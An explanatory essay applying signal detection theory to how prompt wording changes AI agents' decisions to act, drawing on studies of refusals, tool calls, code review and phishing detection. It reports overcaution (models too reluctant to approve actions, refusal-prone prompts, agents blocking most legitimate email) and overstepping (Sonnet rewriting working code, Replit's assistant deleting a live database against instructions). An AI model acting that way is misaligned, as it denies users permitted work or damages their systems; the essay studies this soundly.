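Most of the experiments so far give each prompt one score, the share of tasks an agent solves. But an agent often has to decide whether to take an action, such as reporting a bug, refusing a request, calling a tool or stopping to ask. It can err by acting when it shouldn't or by not acting when it should. An instruction to be careful may reduce one kind of error and increase the other.

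An agent that reviews changes to a program, for example, has four possible outcomes:

| | The change is faulty | The change is sound |
|---|---|---|
| The agent reports a fault | True alarm | False alarm |
| The agent stays silent | Miss | Correct silence |

Sensitivity is the share of cases requiring action where the agent acts, which here is the number of true alarms divided by the number of faulty changes. Specificity is the share of cases requiring no action where the agent does not act, which here is the number of correct silences divided by the number of sound changes. The same table works for an agent that screens requests if harmful requests replace faulty changes and refusals replace reports.

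### "Report a fault only when you are sure"

In an example with invented numbers, the agent reviews 1,000 changes, 100 of them faulty, first with a plain prompt and then with an added line telling it to report a fault only when it is sure.

| | Plain prompt | Only when sure |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 80% | 53% |
| Specificity | 90% | 98% |
| True alarms | 80 | 53 |
| False alarms | 90 | 18 |
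| Reports that are right | 47% | 75% |
| Changes judged correctly | 89% | 93.5% |

The added line would lower the score by 27 points on a benchmark that counted only the faults found, but raise it by 4.5 points on one that counted every correct judgement. With the line, the team misses 27 more faults but gets 72 fewer false alarms, so the line is worth having unless a missed fault does more than 2.7 times as much harm as a false alarm. Missing a bug that charges customers twice surely does that much harm, but missing a misspelt comment doesn't.

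Signal detection theory, a statistical account of decisions made on uncertain evidence, can show whether the agent has become any better at telling faulty changes from sound ones. Imagine that the agent gives every change a suspicion score. The scores of sound changes form one bell curve, and the scores of faulty changes form another of the same width, further to the right. The agent reports every change whose score exceeds a threshold. The distance between the two peaks, in standard deviations, is called d′ ("d-prime") and measures discrimination:

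d′ = z(sensitivity) + z(specificity)

The function z converts a share into a position on the bell curve. With the plain prompt, 90% of sound changes fall below the threshold, so the threshold is 1.28 standard deviations above the peak for sound changes. Since 80% of faulty changes fall above it, the threshold is also 0.84 standard deviations below the peak for faulty changes, which puts the two peaks 2.12 apart. With the added line, the threshold is 2.05 above the peak for sound changes and 0.08 below the peak for faulty ones, so the peaks are 2.13 apart. The added line has raised the agent's threshold without changing its discrimination.

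A real comparison would have sampling error. With 1,000 changes, the standard error of d′ is about 0.15 for each prompt, so a true difference of 0.4 between the prompts could go unnoticed.

An instruction that gets the agent to gather new evidence can improve both rates. Suppose the prompt asks the agent to list every suspected fault, write a test for each and report only those the tests confirm. The list contains 90 of the 100 faulty changes and 180 of the 900 sound ones, which again gives a d′ of 2.1. If the tests then confirm 85 of the faulty changes and wrongly confirm 45 of the sound ones, sensitivity is 85%, specificity is 95% and d′ is 2.7. This works only if the tests are informative, and the palindrome test in Luu's experiment was not.

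Anthropic's *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code* describes a product in which several agents look for bugs in parallel, then check their findings to filter out false alarms. The share of Anthropic's own code changes that receive substantive comments rose from 16% to 54%. That increase doesn't show how well the product tells real bugs from false alarms, because a reviewer with a lower threshold for commenting would also comment more often.

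### Evidence that prompts move the threshold

People who build agents mostly use these ideas informally, without measuring both rates. The more formal studies of language models are recent, and none measures how added instructions change an agent's d′ on long tasks.

The closest test concerns refusals. For *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety*, Gupta and Tanwisuth (2026) wrote eight families of system prompts that stressed priorities such as answering, refusing or asking for clarification. Each family had three levels of clarity. Vague prompts only named a priority, explicit ones also specified when it applied, and the clearest also gave a default for uncertain cases. Ten open-weight models responded to 850 harmful and harmless requests under these prompts. To save money, the researchers tested GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro on only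 28–30 requests.

All 13 models were more inclined to refuse when prompts stressed refusing than when they stressed answering. Clearer prompts also made them more inclined to refuse, but hardly changed how well they told harmful requests from harmless ones. Average d′, which measures this ability, was 2.36 with vague prompts, 2.35 with explicit ones and 2.41 with the clearest. A model with these averages would refuse about 75% of harmful requests and 5% of harmless ones with a vague prompt, and about 80% and 6% with the clearest.

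The prompts affected discrimination somewhat. Average d′ ranged from 2.25 for prompts that stressed evidence to 2.46 for those that stressed answering, though the direction of such differences varied between models. With other factors set aside, prompt family explained about 8% of the variation in d′ and 29% in the threshold.

These estimates depend on how a small Llama model sorted the responses, and its final labels matched a human's on only 72 of 105. The analysis also counts clarifying questions as failures to refuse, although they made up around a third of all responses and are often the right reply to an unclear request.

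Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Sensitivity or Criterion?*, studied how 44 open models decide whether to act. They use "sensitivity" for what this section calls discrimination. Their questions describe a situation and a tool, such as a very dry room and a humidifier, and ask whether using the tool is wise. A companion question keeps the humidifier but makes the room dangerously wet, so a model can't get both right just by knowing what a humidifier does.

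Of the 21 models whose thresholds the researchers could measure well, 18 were too reluctant to approve an action. Nearly all the retested models stayed reluctant when the researchers rephrased the question in five ways. But in four models, the reluctance was mainly a preference for the word "No". The researchers detected this by asking whether using the tool would be a mistake, so that "No" meant approval.

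Models can need opposite instructions even when their scores are nearly the same. On When2Call, a test of when to use a tool, Gemma 2 9B and Phi-3.5 mini had balanced accuracies (the average of sensitivity and specificity) of 65% and 64%. Gemma rarely called the tool even when it should have, while Phi called it on most questions, including many that didn't need it. An instruction to call the tool more readily should help Gemma and hurt Phi.

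Dong and colleagues moved the threshold by altering the models' internal activity rather than their prompts. On When2Call, this made a Mistral model call the tool on 55% of questions, up from 37%, but its accuracy fell by 3.2 points. Pushing models towards action lowered balanced accuracy in 12 of 25 model-benchmark pairings. A prompt that moves only the threshold should have similarly mixed effects.

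The simple formula for d′ can also mislead when the two bell curves have different widths. Cacioli (2026), in *LLMs as Signal Detectors*, found different widths in three models tested on factual questions, with a ratio between 0.52 and 0.63 for models trained to follow instructions. If the review agent had a ratio of 0.6, with faulty changes more spread out, raising the threshold to reach 98% specificity would leave sensitivity at 65%. The formula would then give a d′ of 2.4 instead of 2.1, although discrimination had not improved. An agent whose sensitivity fell to 53% would have become worse, even though the formula would still give 2.1. *Represented but misread* (2026) also reports that attempts to shift only the threshold changed d′ by amounts too large to ignore.

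### A phishing detector with ten prompts

A prompt that tells a model what to look for can change much more than the threshold. *The System Prompt Is the Attack Surface* (Litvak, 2026) tested this on agents that decide whether to follow the link in an email. The test set had 1,000 phishing emails and 1,000 legitimate ones, with text written by a model and real malicious links in the phishing emails. Eleven models judged every email with each of ten prompts, for a total of 220,000 judgements.

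Six of the prompts gave only general guidance. The table shows four of them, averaged over the models.

| Prompt | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
| Protect the user and "err on the side of caution" | 93% | 43% |
| Minimal description of the task | 57% | 77% |
| Be helpful and avoid being overly restrictive | 60% | 64% |
| Save a busy boss time and don't verify excessively | 45% | 74% |

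With the cautious prompt, agents caught 36 percentage points more phishing than with the minimal prompt and wrongly blocked 34 points more legitimate email, roughly as they would with a lower threshold for blocking. But the efficiency prompt made both rates worse, so telling an agent not to spend time on verification may have made its judgements less accurate as well as less cautious. Individual models varied far more than these averages suggest. GPT-4o mini missed under 1% of phishing emails with the cautious prompt and 97% with the efficiency prompt.

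Because an email agent that blocks much legitimate mail is useless, Litvak devised a measure called Safetility that penalises false alarms heavily:

Safetility = sensitivity² ÷ (1 + (false-alarm rate ÷ 10%)⁵)

The false-alarm rate is 100% minus specificity. An agent with 90% sensitivity scores 79% if it blocks 5% of legitimate email, but only 2.5% if it blocks 20%. Four of the 110 combinations of model and prompt scored above 85%.

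Safetility helps in choosing a threshold, but it doesn't measure discrimination. The code-review agent would score 32% with the plain prompt, 28% when told to report only if sure, and 45% at a threshold in between that gives 68% sensitivity and 95% specificity, although its d′ would be the same in all three cases.

Three other prompts directed the models to specific signals, mainly whether the link in an email led to the sender's own domain. The next table compares each model's average across the six general prompts with its result on the one of these three that gave it the best Safetility.

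| Model | General prompts: sensitivity, specificity | Best specific prompt: sensitivity, specificity |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 32.8%, 84.9% | 93.7%, 96.2% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 72.2%, 75.0% | 96.7%, 95.0% |
| GPT-5.2 | 94.7%, 48.3% | 93.4%, 98.0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 94.6%, 18.8% | 90.9%, 92.9% |
| Qwen3 235B | 56.6%, 67.2% | 96.9%, 56.7% |

Both rates improved in six of the 11 models, including GPT-4o mini and Grok. Choosing the best of three prompts on the same emails inflates the results somewhat, but it can't fully explain gains this large.

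The models that already caught most phishing lost some sensitivity. The largest loss came with the prompt to rely primarily on the match between sender and link, which cut Claude Haiku's sensitivity from 94.6% to 75.4%. Litvak calls this the "Instruction Specificity Paradox" and argues that the models treated the main signal as almost the only one and stopped using other clues that had worked.

That may well be right, but the same prompt cut Haiku's false-alarm rate from 81.2% to about 2.6%. Its d′ rose from roughly 0.7 to 2.6, and its accuracy rose from 57% to 86%. Haiku had caught so much phishing with the general prompts partly because it blocked nearly everything. The 19-point loss is therefore poor evidence that specific instructions make a capable model worse at telling phishing from legitimate email.

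However, the gains depended on the test set. In 98.4% of the legitimate emails in the main test, the link and the sender shared a domain, but real colleagues often send links to shared documents or video calls hosted elsewhere. On 100 extra legitimate emails with such links, GPT-4o mini blocked 72% and Grok blocked 89%, compared with 3.8% and 1.1% in the main test. A rule that raises d′ on one set of cases can greatly lower specificity on another.

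### Cautious and bold wording in other tests

While developing the prompts, Litvak also tried requiring high-confidence evidence before blocking an email. Sensitivity fell to about 50%, while another prompt in the same round reached 88%. Asking for caution twice could also lower sensitivity. Gemini 3 Flash caught 98.5% of phishing with a security-minded system prompt alone, but only 85.7% when the request also warned about phishing. Litvak doesn't give false-alarm rates for these two comparisons, so the drops could come from a higher threshold for blocking, a worse ability to tell phishing from legitimate email, or both.

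LatchBio's *Why An Open Source Harness Outperforms Claude Code On Frontier Biology Tasks* also found, in a controlled test, that cautious wording lowered scores. The company added single clauses to the short system prompt of Pi, a coding tool, and kept the model, Claude Opus 4.8, the same. One clause told the agent to make minimal claims and report no robust difference when an effect was small or borderline. Scores fell on both the 100 short tasks and the 21 long ones. The company did not separate unsupported claims from missed findings, so we can't tell whether the clause at least reduced false alarms.

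Telling an agent to keep checking doesn't always make it more cautious. In one of the short tasks, an image compared three drug candidates, and the right answer was that none should advance. With Pi's minimal prompt, Opus reached that answer in 8–12 steps. In Claude Code, whose prompt stresses planning and verification, it took 27–30 steps and recommended a candidate in all three runs. Claude Code also has different tools, but when LatchBio gave Pi only an added instruction to plan and verify, Pi's results resembled Claude Code's.

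Imbue's *How AI code review can make correct code worse* (2026) reports that a weaker model did better when allowed to leave some issues unfixed. One agent wrote code, another reviewed it, and a third fixed the problems the reviewer found. When told to "Fix the issues identified", Claude Sonnet sometimes rewrote code that already worked. In one case it changed 113 lines across eight files, and the number of tests passed fell from 16 of 17 to eight. Telling it to fix an issue only when confident, or to skip any it couldn't fix safely, eliminated these severe failures. Claude Opus was largely unaffected.

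Imbue doesn't report how many real problems Sonnet then left unfixed. If Sonnet skipped good and bad fixes alike, the softer wording only raised its threshold for making a fix. But it may have skipped mostly the fixes it would have got wrong, in which case its confidence was a useful guide to which fixes were right.

Longer reviews also led to larger edits, especially from Sonnet, which changed an average of 46 lines when it saw the reviewer's full reasoning and 19 when it saw only a summary. Opus changed 11 and 9 lines, respectively. The extra background evidently led Sonnet, the weaker model, to attempt more than the reviewer had asked for.

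Threats seem to have little effect. *Trust Over Fear* (WUJI, 2026) tested Claude Sonnet 4 on nine debugging scenarios with no extra prompt, a prompt that threatened to replace the agent, or a prompt that expressed trust in it. The table shows averages over five runs of all nine scenarios.

| Prompt | Investigation steps | Issues found beyond those described |
|---|---|---|
| No extra prompt | 27.6 | 38.6 |
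| Threats | 30.8 | 42.4 |
| Trust | 48.0 | 48.2 |

The differences between threats and no extra prompt could easily be due to chance. The trust prompt, which WUJI developed, did better, but it also contained a five-step debugging method, so the gain may have had little to do with trust. The study also doesn't count false reports, so the agent may have had a lower threshold for calling something an issue when given that prompt. The paper's earlier, smaller experiment is harder to rely on. For the trust prompt, the paper reports 51 hidden issues but only 33 issues in total, although the total is supposed to include the hidden ones.

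Tessl, a company that sells tools for coding agents, tested the effect of telling agents in a preamble that someone would review their finished work. One preamble began "Complete the task carefully." On strong current models, correctness, code quality and token use changed no more than chance would explain.

The strongest claim about cautious wording comes from tianpan.co's *The Words You Choose in Your System Prompt*, which says that agents told to avoid mistakes hedge more, escalate more and complete fewer tasks than agents told to prioritise accuracy. The post says that this difference shows up in evaluation logs but doesn't provide any. It also cites debugging research as showing that fear-based wording makes agents stop earlier, whereas WUJI's threatened agents took slightly more steps than agents given no extra prompt. In Luu's experiment, "make no mistakes" had no visible effect on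 behaviour.

The claim could still be true of some agents and some wordings, such as the repeated "ask first" that OpenAI warns against. But none of these tests measured false alarms, escalation and task completion together, so they can't show whether cautious wording does more harm than good.

### Do constraints buy consistency?

The case for constraints is usually that they make agents predictable. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, offer ways to measure this. Their Princeton University team ran every task five times and defined outcome consistency as the average over tasks of

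(2p − 1)²

where p is the share of runs that succeed. A task that always succeeds or always fails scores 1, and a task that succeeds half the time scores 0. An 80% success rate scores only 0.36. Separate measures cover whether the agent takes similar actions on each run, whether it takes them in the same order, and whether its costs are stable.

The team also had GPT-4o rewrite each task in five ways without changing its meaning. Robustness to rewording is the agent's accuracy on the rewritten tasks divided by its accuracy on the originals, with a maximum of 1. This measure can miss large changes in which tasks the agent solves. If rewording causes ten new failures and ten new successes, the agent still scores 1. The Wharton study of politeness found that wording effects on single questions tend to cancel out.

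Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models released over 24 months, up to GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, on two benchmarks. GAIA has 165 open-ended research tasks. τ-bench simulates airline customer service and has 26 tasks the team trusted. Accuracy rose much faster than reliability. Outcome consistency stayed low even in the newest models. Agents took similar kinds of action on each run but varied the order. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, perhaps because larger models can solve a problem in more ways. Robustness to rewording varied widely between models and improved modestly in the latest ones.

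These results show that agents are inconsistent. They do not show whether instructions make agents more consistent, because the team never compared a prompt with a longer or stricter version. Princeton University's *Key Findings* reports moderate gains in reliability on structured tasks and barely any on open-ended ones. The two benchmarks also differ in subject, tools and difficulty, so this gap does not establish that tighter constraints would help.

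The order export shows why the answer may depend on what should be consistent. The table applies the Princeton formula to the invented success rates from the probability model, assuming the agent obeys each instruction perfectly.

| Export and instruction | Runs that use batches | Success rate | Outcome consistency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary export, no method given | 70% | 56.5% | 0.02 |
| Ordinary export, "Fetch the orders in batches" | 100% | 60% | 0.04 |
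| Ordinary export, "Add an index" | 0% | 90% | 0.64 |
| Export that needs an index, no method given | 70% | 4.5% | 0.83 |
| Export that needs an index, "Fetch the orders in batches" | 100% | 0% | 1.00 |

Telling the agent to use batches makes its method completely predictable but hardly affects whether an ordinary export will work. On the export that needs an index, the agent always fails under this instruction, so its results are perfectly consistent. Someone auditing the agent's work may still value the predictable method, but a customer waiting for the file cares about the outcome.

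Experiments show that instructions can make methods more uniform, as naming an algorithm did in the study by Narula and colleagues. There is less evidence about outcomes. The best evidence comes from the Wharton study, where an instruction about answer format made two 2024 models more consistent on multiple-choice questions. Nobody appears to have shown that adding instructions makes a current agent's outcomes more consistent or less sensitive to rewording.

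Anthropic says that Claude Opus 4.8 interprets prompts literally and that this suits "pipelines where you want predictable behavior", but it gives no figures. Interpreting prompts literally should make the model follow constraints more reliably. It could also make wording matter more, since the model won't extend an instruction from one item to the next unless told to. Even then, an instruction doesn't guarantee compliance. Rabanser and colleagues cite Replit's coding assistant, which deleted a live database despite instructions not to.

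They use "predictability" differently, to mean whether an agent's stated confidence matches its results. An instruction to report only when sure can work only if the agent is more confident when it is right than when it is wrong. In recent models, average confidence has come closer to average accuracy. The ability to tell successes from failures has generally improved on τ-bench but not on GAIA, where some of the newest models do worse than older ones. The instruction may therefore be safer in structured work like τ-bench's than in open-ended research like GAIA's.

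### When nobody can list the cases

Measuring sensitivity and specificity requires cases with known answers. An email is either phishing or legitimate, but a change to a program can be sound by one standard and faulty by another. Imbue had an agent review 15 changes that passed every test, and it raised issues with eight of them. In six cases it flagged missing tests, and in the other two it found real problems or possible edge cases. The reviewer's specificity was 47% if passing the tests makes a change sound, but it may have raised no false alarms if a missing test counts as a fault.

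Open-ended tasks make the problem worse. Someone looking for hidden bugs in a large program doesn't know how many there are, so the issues WUJI counted can't be converted into a sensitivity. It is even harder to count the times an agent was right not to object, because it could have raised any number of objections at every step. A request for a story or a new product contains no cases in which the right response is to do nothing.

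An agent that receives an ambiguous request might answer it, refuse it, ask a question or offer safer help. Because d′ uses only two response categories, Gupta and Tanwisuth had to merge all the responses except refusal to calculate it. In their data, prompts that stressed clarification raised the share of clarifying questions from 32% to 47%. Whether that is an improvement depends on how many of the requests needed a question, which d′ for refusals doesn't measure.

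The framework still applies to particular decisions within a larger task. An agent building an application will sometimes have to decide whether to delete a file, spend money or ask its user before continuing. A developer can collect examples of one such decision, label which ones called for action, and compare sensitivity and specificity with and without an instruction. The result would show how the instruction affects that decision, but not how it affects the application's design.
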